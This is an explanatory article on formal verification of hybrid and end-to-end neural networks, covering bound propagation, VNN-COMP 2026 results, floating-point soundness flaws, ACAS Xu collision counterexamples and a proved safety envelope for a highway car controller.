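# Are hybrid analytic and learned models easier to verify than end-to-end neural networks?

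## What can be verified, and where the formulas sit in a hybrid model

A hybrid model combines formulas or rules written by people with neural networks trained on data. The hand-written part can be physical laws, a simulator, logical rules or a numerical solver. A climate model that solves the equations of air flow and uses a network only for the clouds is a hybrid, and so is a car whose network passes its commands through a hand-written safety check. In an end-to-end system, a trained network maps the raw input, such as camera images, directly to the final output, such as a steering angle, with no hand-written stage.

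Hybrids suit fields where people already know part of the answer. Samadi and Schuppert (2026), in *From Hybrid Mechanistic—Data-Driven Modeling Toward Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give the example of a bioreactor, a tank in which cells grow. Engineers know how mass balances in the tank but lack a good formula for the growth rate at a given concentration and temperature, so a network learns the rate from data and the known equations compute the rest. They credit such models with the interpretability, data efficiency and extrapolation of the equations inside them. Advocates often add that hybrids are easier to prove things about and easier to debug. Whether that holds depends on what a proof covers and where in the system the formulas sit.

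### Specifications, proofs and tests

Verification starts from a specification, a precise statement of what a system must do for every input in a stated set. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) writes a specification as a condition P on the input and a condition Q on the output. A network f meets the specification if, for every input x, P(x) implies Q(f(x)). In ACAS Xu, the field's oldest benchmark, a network for aircraft collision avoidance reads five measurements of a nearby aircraft and picks one of five advisories. One specification requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

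The usual specification for image classifiers is robustness, which requires that, for a given input x̂ and small numbers ε and δ, every x with ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε satisfies ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ. This means a small change to the input makes only a small change to the output. A robust classifier can still be wrong at x̂. People settle for robustness because nobody can write down a mathematical condition for which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. A formula such as "the power flowing into this node equals the power flowing out" can serve directly as a specification, without a dataset.

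Formal verification is a mathematical proof, usually by computer, that a specification holds for every input in a specified set. Testing runs the system on a finite list of inputs, which can expose failures but doesn't check any other inputs. A statistical guarantee falls between the two. If 1,000 inputs drawn at random all pass, the failure rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, provided future inputs come from the same distribution as the sample. A proof doesn't depend on how the inputs arise, so it also covers rare inputs that an attacker would look for, but only if they are in the specified set.

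A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it always reaches an answer, given enough time. A sound but incomplete verifier sometimes returns "unknown". Cordeiro and colleagues note that the verification problem is NP-complete even for simple networks, so no known complete verifier is fast in every case.

### Bound propagation and splitting

Most leading verifiers rely on bound propagation, which computes guaranteed upper and lower limits on a network's output by passing limits through it layer by layer. A toy network with one input and two neurons is enough to show the method:

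f(x) = relu(x) − relu(x − 1), for x in [0, 2]

Here relu(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Over this range relu(x) lies in [0, 2] and relu(x − 1) lies in [0, 1]. Combining the extremes of these ranges gives limits of [−1, 2] for f. These limits are sound, since no output falls outside them, but they are loose because the calculation treats the two terms as if each had its own x. An output of −1 would need x = 0 to make the first term 0 and x = 2 to make the second term 1.

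Splitting the input range at x = 1 helps. On [0, 1] the second term is always 0, so f lies in [0, 1]. On [1, 2] the first term lies in [1, 2] and the second in [0, 1], so f lies in [0, 2]. Together the halves give [0, 2]. The true range is [0, 1], because for x above 1 the function is x − (x − 1) = 1. Cutting [1, 2] into ten equal pieces would lower the upper limit to 1.1, and a hundred pieces would lower it to 1.01.

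Propagating straight-line bounds instead of constant ones gives a tighter result. On [0, 2], relu(x) equals x, and relu(x − 1) lies between the lines x − 1 and x/2. So f is at least x − x/2, which is never negative, and at most x − (x − 1), which is 1. This gives the exact range, [0, 1], without splitting. The choice of line matters, because the line 0 also lies below relu(x − 1), but using it instead of x − 1 raises the upper limit back to 2. Modern verifiers therefore search for good slopes as they compute the bounds.

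In a real network, no choice of slopes is tight everywhere, and loose limits cause false alarms, where the computed range crosses the safety threshold although no actual output does. The standard solution is branch and bound. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes how the verifier splits the problem, either by dividing the input set or by fixing an undecided relu neuron as on or off, and then computes limits for each subproblem. The verifier certifies the property once every subproblem passes, and refutes it once any subproblem yields a counterexample. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes splitting the problem when a false alarm arises, because limits are tighter on smaller problems.

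The drawback is that each undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so thirty of them allow about a billion combinations. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes a search tree that grows exponentially, which verifiers limit with heuristics that prune branches early. For small networks, some tools instead encode the network as an integer program and solve it with a commercial solver.

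### Three places for a formula

A formula can be placed in the **training loss**, the score that training tries to reduce. A developer can add a term that penalises violations of a physical equation or a logical rule. Cordeiro and colleagues call translating a specification into a loss the weakest form of property-based training, and they point to published mismatches between what the loss rewards and what a verifier later checks, even for robustness. The deployed model is still a plain network that doesn't contain the formula, so a proof about it has to work through its weights, as with any other network.

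Training can make that proof easier by favouring weights that give tight limits, but it does not guarantee one. In a benchmark from Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, a leading verifier spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 robustness questions about six image classifiers trained for provable robustness. It left 2,994 questions unanswered, including 14% of those about one wide network.

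**Inside the deployed computation.** Samadi and Schuppert write many hybrid designs in a single form, y = Comp(M(x), N(x, M(x))), where M is the formula part, N is the network and Comp is the rule that combines them. Suppose the formula is g, the network n supplies a correction, and the rule clips that correction to ±0.1:

y = g(x) + clip(n(x), −0.1, 0.1)

Then y is within 0.1 of g(x) for every x. The proof takes one line and does not depend on the weights of n, so it holds for a network of any size, even one that is badly trained or that an attacker has swapped in. Verifying the network alone would take more work.

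The guarantee does not show that g is correct. If the true value is 5 and g(x) is 3, the output lies between 2.9 and 3.1, and the clip prevents the network from correcting the error. Widening the clip lets the network correct larger errors but weakens the guarantee proportionally.

The bioreactor model has no clip, but its structure guarantees that mass is conserved whatever growth rate the network supplies. A forecast with a badly wrong growth rate therefore still passes a check on conservation of mass. Other designs use a gate that decides which submodel to trust, or a rule that reduces the network's influence when inputs leave the training range. Any guarantee about such a system depends on the gate or rule working correctly, so a learned gate needs verification too.

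A formula can sit outside the network as a plant model, the equations that describe how the controlled aircraft, car or patient responds to commands. The plant model is used in the proof but never runs in the product. It allows the proof to cover closed-loop properties, which concern the network acting repeatedly on a system that responds, as well as open-loop properties, which concern a single output of the network. This matters because networks that met their open-loop specifications have still allowed collisions between simulated aircraft.

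A formula can also run alongside the network as a check. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend an arrangement called Simplex, in which a learned controller drives, a monitor watches for unsafe behaviour, and a simpler, verified controller takes over when the monitor raises an alarm. As with the clipped correction, the learned part needs no proof. Safety then depends on the monitor detecting trouble early enough for the verified controller to recover.

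### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The best public measure of the field is VNN-COMP, an annual competition that began in 2020. Each problem, or instance, consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen tools from eleven teams. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that seven tools finished the previous year's round.

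The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the regular track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which a group at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

The 94% flatters the field a little. Nearly a third of the instances come from one benchmark of small text classifiers, all of which the winner solved; without them its share is 91%. The results for α,β-CROWN vary a good deal by type of network:

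| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu aircraft advisories | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Text classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
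| Power grid predictions | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Quadrotor stability | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |

Some ACAS Xu instances originally took days to verify and others never finished, but three tools now solve all 186 with a limit of under two minutes per instance. A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The VGG-16 network is roughly two thousand times larger than the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled every VGG-16 question, some of which allow changes to only one pixel. The benchmark's designers made the transformers shallow and narrow to make them easier to verify. Those transformers classify only about 60% of clean images correctly, and the proofs cover changes of at most 1/255 of the brightness range per pixel.

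Two benchmarks in the table are directly relevant to hybrids because their designers built physics into the file given to the verifier. In the power grid benchmark, a network predicts how to run the grid, and a hand-written second stage uses sines, cosines and squares to compute how far the prediction violates the grid's constraints. The top three tools solved 68, 66 and 48 of the 69 instances.

The quadrotor benchmark instead replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small network trained to imitate them, so that the verifier had to handle only ReLU functions. Two tools then solved all 80 instances, and no other tool solved more than nine. The formula was the obstacle in that case, but a proof about the imitation network applies to the real equations only if someone also bounds the difference between the two.

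Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Agate, an early prototype, had 955 such cases, partly because of a last-minute bug in its output code. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58 and the winner one. Some results were credited as proofs but did not prove the property. SobolBox samples the network and searches for extreme outputs, and its developer describes its positive verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. NNV has an option for large networks that gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

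Wrong proofs are also hard to catch, because the organisers can penalise one only if somebody produces a counterexample or the answer is known in advance. A tool named ACT received full marks for returning proofs on all 200 vision transformer instances, while the winner proved 123. ACT may be better on transformers, but it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. The designers of the transformer benchmark also warn that they had mostly filtered out images with known counterexamples, so the benchmark may not expose an unsound tool.

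### When arithmetic breaks a proof

Most verifiers assume exact real-number arithmetic, but computers round. In single precision, (1 + 10⁸) − 10⁸ gives 0, while 1 + (10⁸ − 10⁸) gives 1. The same network can therefore return slightly different outputs depending on the order in which a chip adds numbers, and a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold for the network as it runs.

Jia and Rinard (2020) turned this into an attack in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They trained small image classifiers on two standard datasets and used MIPVerify, a complete verifier. For each test image, they lowered the brightness until the verifier could only just certify it, then used the verifier to find the nearby image closest to changing the classification. They nudged that image at random by amounts of about 10⁻⁷ until the real program misclassified it. They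 tried 32 images from each dataset on five implementations of the same network, for a total of 320 cases. In 82 cases, they found a misclassified image nearby even though the verifier had certified that there were none. Of those 82 cases, 32 came from one fast convolution method on graphics cards.

The result shows that "for every input" was false, but not that a quarter of certificates fail in ordinary use, because these images were constructed to sit on the edge of the certified region. Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a slightly larger region than needed carries no guarantee either, because an attacker who also controls the weights can enlarge the rounding error at will. Sound alternatives include restricting the network to coarse, discrete values and tracking rounding in both directions, though tracking rounding ties the proof to one particular implementation.

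Newer verifiers still have this problem. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the precision and order of the arithmetic used to run them and change their behaviour in response. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Another approach is to verify the program code itself, including its rounding. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), Cordeiro and colleagues provide 912 test problems for this, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters, but report that existing software verifiers struggle with the scale of neural network code.

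Rounding also made the competition's scoring inconsistent. Earlier rounds accepted counterexamples that violated the specification's constraints by a small tolerance, so one tool could get credit for proving a property and another for refuting it. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers compute the output themselves on a fixed software version. If the output also meets the conditions exactly, the counterexample is accepted, and a tool that claimed a proof can be penalised. If the output meets them only to within 10⁻⁴, the tool that found the counterexample still earns points, but the other tool's proof also counts. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise because the reference program also rounds.

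Even the one-line proof about the clipped correction assumes exact real-number arithmetic. On a computer, rounding can push the sum slightly past 0.1. And if the network returns "not a number", the error value for undefined results, many clip functions return it unchanged.

### Six questions for any verified system

- **What did somebody prove?** A limit on one output, robustness around a few hundred test images and safety over a whole flight are very different achievements.
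- **Of which object?** Cordeiro and colleagues separate the network, the network together with the code that converts its inputs and outputs, and the whole program around them. Carrying a proof from the network to the program takes two further proofs. A surrogate, a network trained to imitate a slower computation, adds another gap.
- **Under which assumptions?** The usual ones are a correct plant model, accurate sensors, exact arithmetic and inputs that stay inside the stated set.
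- **At what cost?** Computing time is the visible part. A narrow clip costs accuracy, and shrinking a network until a verifier can cope may cost more.
- **Compared with what?** VNN-COMP ranks verifiers and does not compare designs. To show that a hybrid is easier to verify, somebody has to set it against an end-to-end network that does the same job about as well.
- **Where would an error show?** In the clipped example, a correction stuck at its limit is a visible sign of trouble, though it does not reveal whether g or n is at fault. Without the clip, the network can absorb the whole of g's error, and the output looks right while the formula inside it is wrong.

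## Aircraft collision avoidance: verified networks that still allowed collisions

ACAS Xu, whose networks supply the verification benchmark described earlier, is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second it compares the position and speed of its own aircraft (the ownship) with those of a nearby aircraft (the intruder) and advises the ownship to turn or carry on. In an early prototype, 45 small neural networks produced the advice. In 2017 researchers proved 130 statements about individual advisories. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, combined the networks with a plant model (the equations of flight) and found simulated collisions, usually in less than a minute of computing.

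### From a two-gigabyte table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu began as a table. Its designers modelled an encounter as a series of decisions with uncertain outcomes, and an optimisation method called dynamic programming gave every advisory a score in every situation. Seven variables describe a situation:

- the distance to the intruder
- the direction of the intruder, as an angle from the ownship's heading
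- the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's
- the ownship's speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation
- the previous advisory

The five advisories are "clear of conflict" (no turn), weak left and weak right (1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (3 degrees per second).

The raw table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Thinning it by a factor of 180 still left 120 million situations and over 2 GB of scores, and the designers wanted a version under 120 MB to fit on older certified hardware. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) trained a surrogate network that needed only 2.4 MB, about a thousandth of the thinned table's size. The network chose a different advisory from the table in 2% of situations.

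That single network took 50 times as long to run as a table lookup, so its developers split the table into 45 parts, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation, and trained a small network on each. The networks that verification researchers use have six layers of 50 neurons each and take the remaining five variables as inputs.

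In 1.5 million simulated encounters with sensor noise, the single network had 1.27 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.55 for the table. Julian and colleagues attribute the network's lower rate to its smooth interpolation, since the table uses the nearest stored situation. The final set of 45 networks roughly matched an updated table, with rates of 1.45 and 1.47 respectively.

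The final design also reintroduced a formula. The table lowers the score of "clear of conflict" during an alert if the aircraft, flying straight, would pass within 4,000 feet of each other. This penalty creates an abrupt jump in the scores, which a network fits badly. Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and added it back after the network had run, using a short calculation of the closest approach. The near-collision rate of the 45 networks fell from 1.85 to 1.56 per 10,000, and a further change to the training brought it to 1.45. The formula made the scores easier for the network to fit, but a proof about the network's raw scores does not cover the added step.

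### What the first proofs covered

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested ten properties of these networks in *Reluplex*. Their verifier extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. It treats the input and output of each relu as separate variables, temporarily allows values that violate the relu function, and repairs these violations one at a time. It splits a relu into its two linear cases only after five repairs. For each property, it either finds an input that violates the property or shows that none exists.

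The table gives the 2017 results, with the wording of properties 6, 9 and 10 taken from *UR4NNV* (2024), a later paper on verification.

| Property | Networks tested | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the "clear of conflict" score stays within a fixed limit | 45 | 41 hold, 4 ran out of time |
| 2. Similar situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 holds, 35 fail |
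| 3 and 4. Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | all hold |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | holds |
| 6 and 10. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 each | both hold |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | ran out of time |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | fails |
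| 9. Intruder near, after "weak right": strong left | 1 | holds |

The proofs were slow. Property 1 took about 110 hours across its 41 successful networks, and property 6 took 50 hours on one network.

The 35 failures of property 2 came from an overly strict specification rather than faulty networks. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, which Katz and colleagues say turned out to be acceptable. The failure of property 8 was a real error in which the network disagreed with the table on an input, and simulations had already shown the same discrepancy.

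None of the ten properties covers where the aircraft will be a second later. A network that alternated between left and right turns every second would satisfy property 3 and might steer the aircraft straight into the other one. Nobody derived the properties from a requirement that the aircraft stay apart, so proving all ten would not prove that the network meets that requirement.

### Working backwards from a collision

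To ask whether the aircraft stay apart, Bak and Tran needed equations for how they move. They assumed that each aircraft flies at constant speed v in direction θ:

ẋ = v cos θ, ẏ = v sin θ

Here ẋ and ẏ are the rates at which its position changes. The intruder never turns. The ownship turns at a constant rate c for one second, until the next advisory arrives. Writing vx and vy for the two components of its velocity and differentiating once more gives

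v̇x = −c·vy, v̇y = c·vx

These equations are linear, which makes the rest of the method possible. Eight numbers describe the two aircraft (two position coordinates and two velocity components for each). Multiplying them by a fixed matrix moves both aircraft one second forward, and multiplying by the inverse matrix moves them one second back. Each matrix turns a set with flat faces into another set with flat faces, so a computer can move infinitely many situations at once without approximating.

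The networks are harder to handle, so Bak and Tran placed a rounding step in front of them. It rounds positions to a 500-foot grid, speeds to steps of 100 feet per second and headings to steps of 1.5 degrees. The networks can then receive only finitely many inputs, so the verifier can run them on every relevant input instead of bounding the outputs of their layers. Jia and Rinard had already used this idea for single-output properties. It works for networks of any size or type that have few input variables.

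The search then runs as follows.

1. **Divide up the collisions.** A collision here means a horizontal distance under 500 feet at the same altitude. Four position squares, 11 ownship speed bands, 12 intruder speed bands, 240 headings, five last advisories and two vertical cases (level flight, or one aircraft climbing or descending through the other's altitude) give 1,267,200 starting partitions.
2. **Step back one second.** For each partition, the matrix for the last advisory gives every situation that could have led there.
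3. **Run the networks.** The program checks each rounded situation in that set and keeps those where a network would actually have issued that advisory.
4. **Repeat or stop.** If a surviving situation has the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart (ten nautical miles, the edge of the system's range), there is a complete path from a normal start to a collision. If no situation survives, that partition is unreachable.
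5. **Replay on the original networks.** The program takes a point inside the set of starting situations and flies it forward without any rounding. If the aircraft still collide, the counterexample is real. If they do not, the program halves one of the rounding steps and searches again.

Bak and Tran proved that the search is sound for the rounded system and that repeated refinement ends with either a proof for the rounded system or a collision in the original one. A proof for the rounded system does not apply to the original networks, because they can give different advice between the rounded points.

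### Four collisions and one narrow proof

The search over the full range of speeds failed almost at once. It usually found a collision in under a minute, and the replays confirmed collisions with the original networks. The published traces include these four:

| Case | Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Final separation (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate turn | 140 | 1,113 | 309 |
| Tail chase | 114 | 1,100 | 254 |
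| Fast ownship | 964 | 1,198 | 499 |
| Slow intruder | 111 | 390 | 471 |

In the immediate-turn case, the system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, and the slow ownship still could not get clear. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range or adding a "do not turn" advisory. The fast-ownship case is marginal because it ends less than two feet inside the 500-foot limit.

They consider the tail chase the most worrying case. The intruder approaches from behind, and the ownship is already moving away from the intruder's path. The system advises "clear of conflict" for seven seconds, then begins a right turn while the aircraft are still 54,500 feet apart. Fifty-four seconds later, it has turned the ownship through 88 degrees, back into the intruder's path. Based on the starting positions and speeds in the trace, the aircraft would have passed about 4,250 feet apart if the ownship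 had flown straight.

Evaluations of collision avoidance systems usually compare the number of near collisions in many simulations with and without the system, so a system can score well overall while causing some collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

Since many failures paired a slow ownship with a fast intruder, Bak and Tran restricted the ownship to 1,000–1,200 feet per second and rounded more finely, with positions to 250 feet and speeds to 50 feet per second. The search found all 3.7 million partitions safe in about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors, so the rounded system is safe in that range, whatever the intruder's speed. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second it was unsafe again, and further refinement led to the fast-ownship collision on the original networks.

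The proof covers speeds from about 590 to 710 knots. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standards for the ACAS X family cap ground speed at 600 knots, so the proof covers only the speeds from about 590 to 600 knots within the range those standards allow. The cap also weakens three of the counterexamples, which need an intruder flying at 650 knots or more. The slow-intruder case is unaffected, because the two aircraft fly at about 66 and 231 knots.

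### Would simulation or an earlier method have done as well?

Bak and Tran simulated 1.5 million random encounters under the same ideal conditions and repeated this 100 times. With both aircraft at the same altitude, each batch contained about 17 collisions on average. Random testing would therefore have revealed that the system was unsafe, but a tester could reasonably have concluded from it that slower intruders posed no danger. Across all 150 million runs, the slowest intruder in any collision flew at 928 feet per second and the fastest ownship at 452. The backward search found collisions with an intruder at 390 and, in a separate case, an ownship at 882.

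Collisions were much rarer when the aircraft were also changing altitude relative to each other, because a random start then had to have the right timing as well. About seven of 150 million such runs ended in a collision, none with an ownship faster than 343 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

Julian and Kochenderfer had tried in 2019 to prove the safety of a simpler system called Horizontal CAS. They fixed the speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second, used fewer and narrower networks, and replaced the angles with x and y coordinates. Their method worked forwards in time, deliberately overestimating the set of reachable states, and took 227 processor-hours to check 74 million partitions. Bak and Tran applied their method to the larger ACAS Xu networks at the same two speeds and proved safety for all 38,400 partitions in 60.6 seconds.

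The comparison somewhat overstates the newer method's advantage. A minute on 128 processors is up to about two processor-hours, so the reduction in processor time is roughly a hundredfold, and the 2019 method could also allow for sensor error, inexact turns and pilot delay. But the 2019 method was poor at finding real failures, because a collision inside an oversized set may not correspond to any actual flight. Both results show that a proof of safety at fixed speeds is little evidence of safety at other speeds. The ACAS Xu networks were safe in rounded form at 200 and 185 feet per second, but they caused collisions elsewhere in the same operating range.

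### An angle that jumps from −π to π

In the slow-intruder case, the system advises a weak left turn for 86 seconds and then switches abruptly to a strong right turn. The aircraft are 4,850 feet apart at the switch and 471 feet apart 16 seconds later.

In the trace, the intruder was almost directly behind the ownship, and its direction moved from −179.3 to 179.4 degrees in one second, a physical shift of just over one degree. The network's input measures direction from −π to π radians, and both ends of that scale are the same direction, so the input jumped from one end to the other. The strong right turn then brought the angle back to −177.4 degrees. But because the previous advisory was now "strong right", a different one of the 45 networks was in use, and it kept issuing "strong right" until the collision.

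Bak and Tran call the jump a likely cause, but they did not retrain the networks without it to see whether the collision went away. Some later evidence from Christensen and colleagues points the same way. They trained networks for Horizontal CAS, which has two angle inputs, and for its vertical counterpart, which has none. The share of situations with errors was 10 to 100 times larger for the horizontal networks. Christensen and colleagues think the jump where angles wrap around is partly responsible, and they propose replacing each angle with its sine and cosine, which do not jump. But each vertical network also had about 75 times as many training points, and they leave testing the sine and cosine inputs to future work.

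The fault lies at the interface between the formulas and the network, where a hand-written conversion from positions to angles turns a smooth motion into a jump between two distant numbers. Katz and colleagues' ten properties did not expose this because each concerns a single moment, and the jump occurs between two moments. The fault could be diagnosed because each input is a named physical quantity that a person can follow from second to second. A similar fault in a network that reads camera images would be much harder to spot.

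### What the flight equations settled and what they assumed

The equations made it possible to determine whether a collision could occur. They defined a collision, linked each advisory to the next situation, and let the search run backwards from a small set of unsafe end states instead of forwards from every possible starting state. Any proof about flight needs such equations, whether the controller is a network, a table or a mixture of the two. The networks contained no physics that made the proof easier, but it helped that they had only a handful of inputs.

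The equations also came with assumptions:

- The sensors are perfect. The real design allows for noise by averaging scores over several possible states.
- The ownship follows each advisory instantly and exactly, at constant speed.
- The intruder flies straight at constant speed.
- Collisions count only at whole seconds. At a closing speed of 2,200 feet per second, two aircraft can cross a circle 1,000 feet wide between checks. Bak and Tran say that enlarging the sets slightly would extend the method to continuous time.

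These assumptions weaken a safety proof more than they weaken a counterexample. A real intruder could fly straight, so a system that fails against a straight-flying intruder has a real defect, even if noise would sometimes push the aircraft apart. A proof under the same assumptions does not cover an intruder that turns, a slow pilot or a faulty sensor. The narrow safety result for fast ownships is therefore the weaker of the two findings, and it is weaker still because it applies only to the rounded system.

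A manufacturer could close that last gap by including the rounding step in the product. Bak and Tran suggest that this could suit certification, although the advice would be slightly worse. The rounded network would behave like a very large lookup table that computes its entries on demand, similar to the tables the networks replaced.

### Work on these networks since 2022

Verifiers have now settled all the original open-loop questions, including those on which Reluplex ran out of time. The 186 instances that Ladner and colleagues used in 2026 apply properties 1 to 4 to all 45 networks and the other six properties to one network each. The benchmark has become easy enough that another team in the same competition rewrites ACAS Xu networks into equivalent ones with more undecided neurons, to make them harder to verify.

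*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) computes upper and lower limits on the probability that an ACAS Xu network breaks a property. For a network already known to fail on some inputs, these limits are more useful than a yes-or-no answer, but they depend on the assumed distribution of encounters.

The counterexamples rule out any proof that the prototype is safe over its full range. For the related vertical networks, *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) proves safety without a time limit in some scenarios and maps the unsafe regions in others.

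Christensen and colleagues instead use a hybrid called a Safety Net. They train a network to imitate the table, run it on every situation in the table, and store the correct advisory wherever the network is wrong. In operation, the system checks these corrections first and uses the network only if the situation is not among them. The hybrid therefore gives exactly the same advisory as the table in every situation the table lists, about 2.2 million for the horizontal system and 36 million for the vertical one. In the best designs, the network gets at least 97% of situations right, so there are few corrections to store. The hybrid is smaller than the full table by almost three orders of magnitude for the horizontal system and by more than one for the vertical system.

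As with the clipped correction, the guarantee doesn't depend on the network's weights, because a bad network only makes the list longer. The check used no bound propagation or plant model, but it covers only the stored points, and real encounters fall between them. An earlier version by other researchers used verifiers to cover the space between the points too, but only for one pair of speeds and one value of the vertical timing. Both proofs show that the system agrees with the table, so the verified system will repeat any mistake in the table. Showing that aircraft following the table avoid each other requires a separate closed-loop analysis.

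None of these findings applies directly to ACAS Xu as aviation standards now define it. The 45 networks come from an early prototype, and the horizontal and vertical systems are related but simplified open-source designs. According to Christensen and colleagues, the state spaces in the full standards are up to ten thousand times larger than the tables they compressed, and their horizontal system fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second.

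## A highway car controller checked against a proved safety envelope

Bak and Tran needed finished networks before they could search for collisions. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) instead started with a proof for a simulated highway car. They proved that the car never hits the one in front as long as each of its actions meets a certain condition, whatever controller picks the actions. Then they checked two trained networks against the condition. Each network had completed 1,000 simulated drives without a crash, but violated the condition in more than 10,000 regions of its input space.

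### A toy car and a proof without a time limit

The method is easiest to see on a car that moves along a line. Its position p must stay above zero, and its controller sets the velocity v directly, at least once every T seconds. The controller may choose any velocity that satisfies

p + Tv > 0

With p = 10 m and T = 0.5 s, v must exceed −20 m/s.

Suppose p is positive when the controller acts. If v is zero or more, p cannot fall. If v is negative, the car is closest to zero at the end of the interval, which lasts at most T seconds, and its position there is at least p + Tv, which is positive. So p is still positive when the controller next acts, and the same argument applies again. A car that starts at a positive position therefore always stays at one. At −19 m/s the toy car reaches 0.5 m after half a second, and its limit is then −1 m/s, so it can get closer to zero but never reach it. The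 car always has an allowed velocity, because v = 0 satisfies the condition at every positive position.

The set of allowed actions is called a control envelope. Prebet and colleagues state and prove such claims in differential dynamic logic, a formal language that describes the controller and the physics together as one program. The claim about the toy car is

T > 0 and p > 0 → [(ctrl; plant)*] p > 0

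Here *ctrl* picks any velocity in the envelope, *plant* lets the car move for up to T seconds, the star repeats the pair any number of times, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". A person guides the proof, mainly by supplying the invariant, a fact that stays true from one repetition to the next (here, p > 0). The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks every step of the proof. Since *ctrl* can pick any allowed velocity, one proof covers every controller that stays inside the envelope.

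### Three ways to use the condition

The ModelPlex algorithm turns the envelope into a formula that a program can evaluate on a controller's inputs and outputs. The formula's most direct use is as the monitor in a Simplex arrangement, which overrides unsafe actions at run time with a fallback such as braking.

Many trained networks rank several actions, so a shield can instead discard those that fail the formula and take the highest-ranked one that remains. The network's ranking still influences the action when its first choice is unsafe. Developers can also use the shield during training.

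The remaining use is to prove in advance that the network never leaves the envelope, which makes run-time checks unnecessary. For the toy car, the network n must satisfy

p > 0 → p + T·n(p) > 0

This is an open-loop property. Teuber and colleagues, who call their method VerSAILLE, proved that the envelope's unlimited-time guarantee also holds for a network with this property. The early ACAS Xu properties had no such link to an unlimited-time guarantee.

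| Use | Work before deployment | Work at run time | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | Envelope proof | One check per action | The fallback can be harsher than necessary |
| Shield | Envelope proof | One check per possible action | Needs a short list of actions to choose from |
| Advance proof | Envelope proof, plus a search through the network | None | Can take hours, and retraining requires a new search |

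The first two uses treat the network as a black box, as the clipped correction described earlier does, so the computation they need barely depends on the network's size. In the worst case, the computation needed for the advance proof grows exponentially with the network's size. The advance proof is still attractive where there is no obvious fallback, or where the action is a continuous quantity rather than a choice from a list.

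### From the toy to the highway

The highway model has two cars in one lane. The car in front may brake or accelerate at any moment, up to its physical limits. The controlled car observes the road at least every T seconds, and its brakes may deliver less than full power but never less than a guaranteed minimum. The idea behind the condition is that, if the front car braked as hard as it could, the controlled car must still be able to stop behind it. For an action that leaves the controlled car moving after T seconds, this becomes

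gap + u²/(2B) > vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b)

where u is the front car's speed, B its hardest braking, v the controlled car's speed, a the acceleration it chooses and b its guaranteed braking. The left side is how far away the front car would come to rest. The right side is the distance the controlled car covers before it stops.

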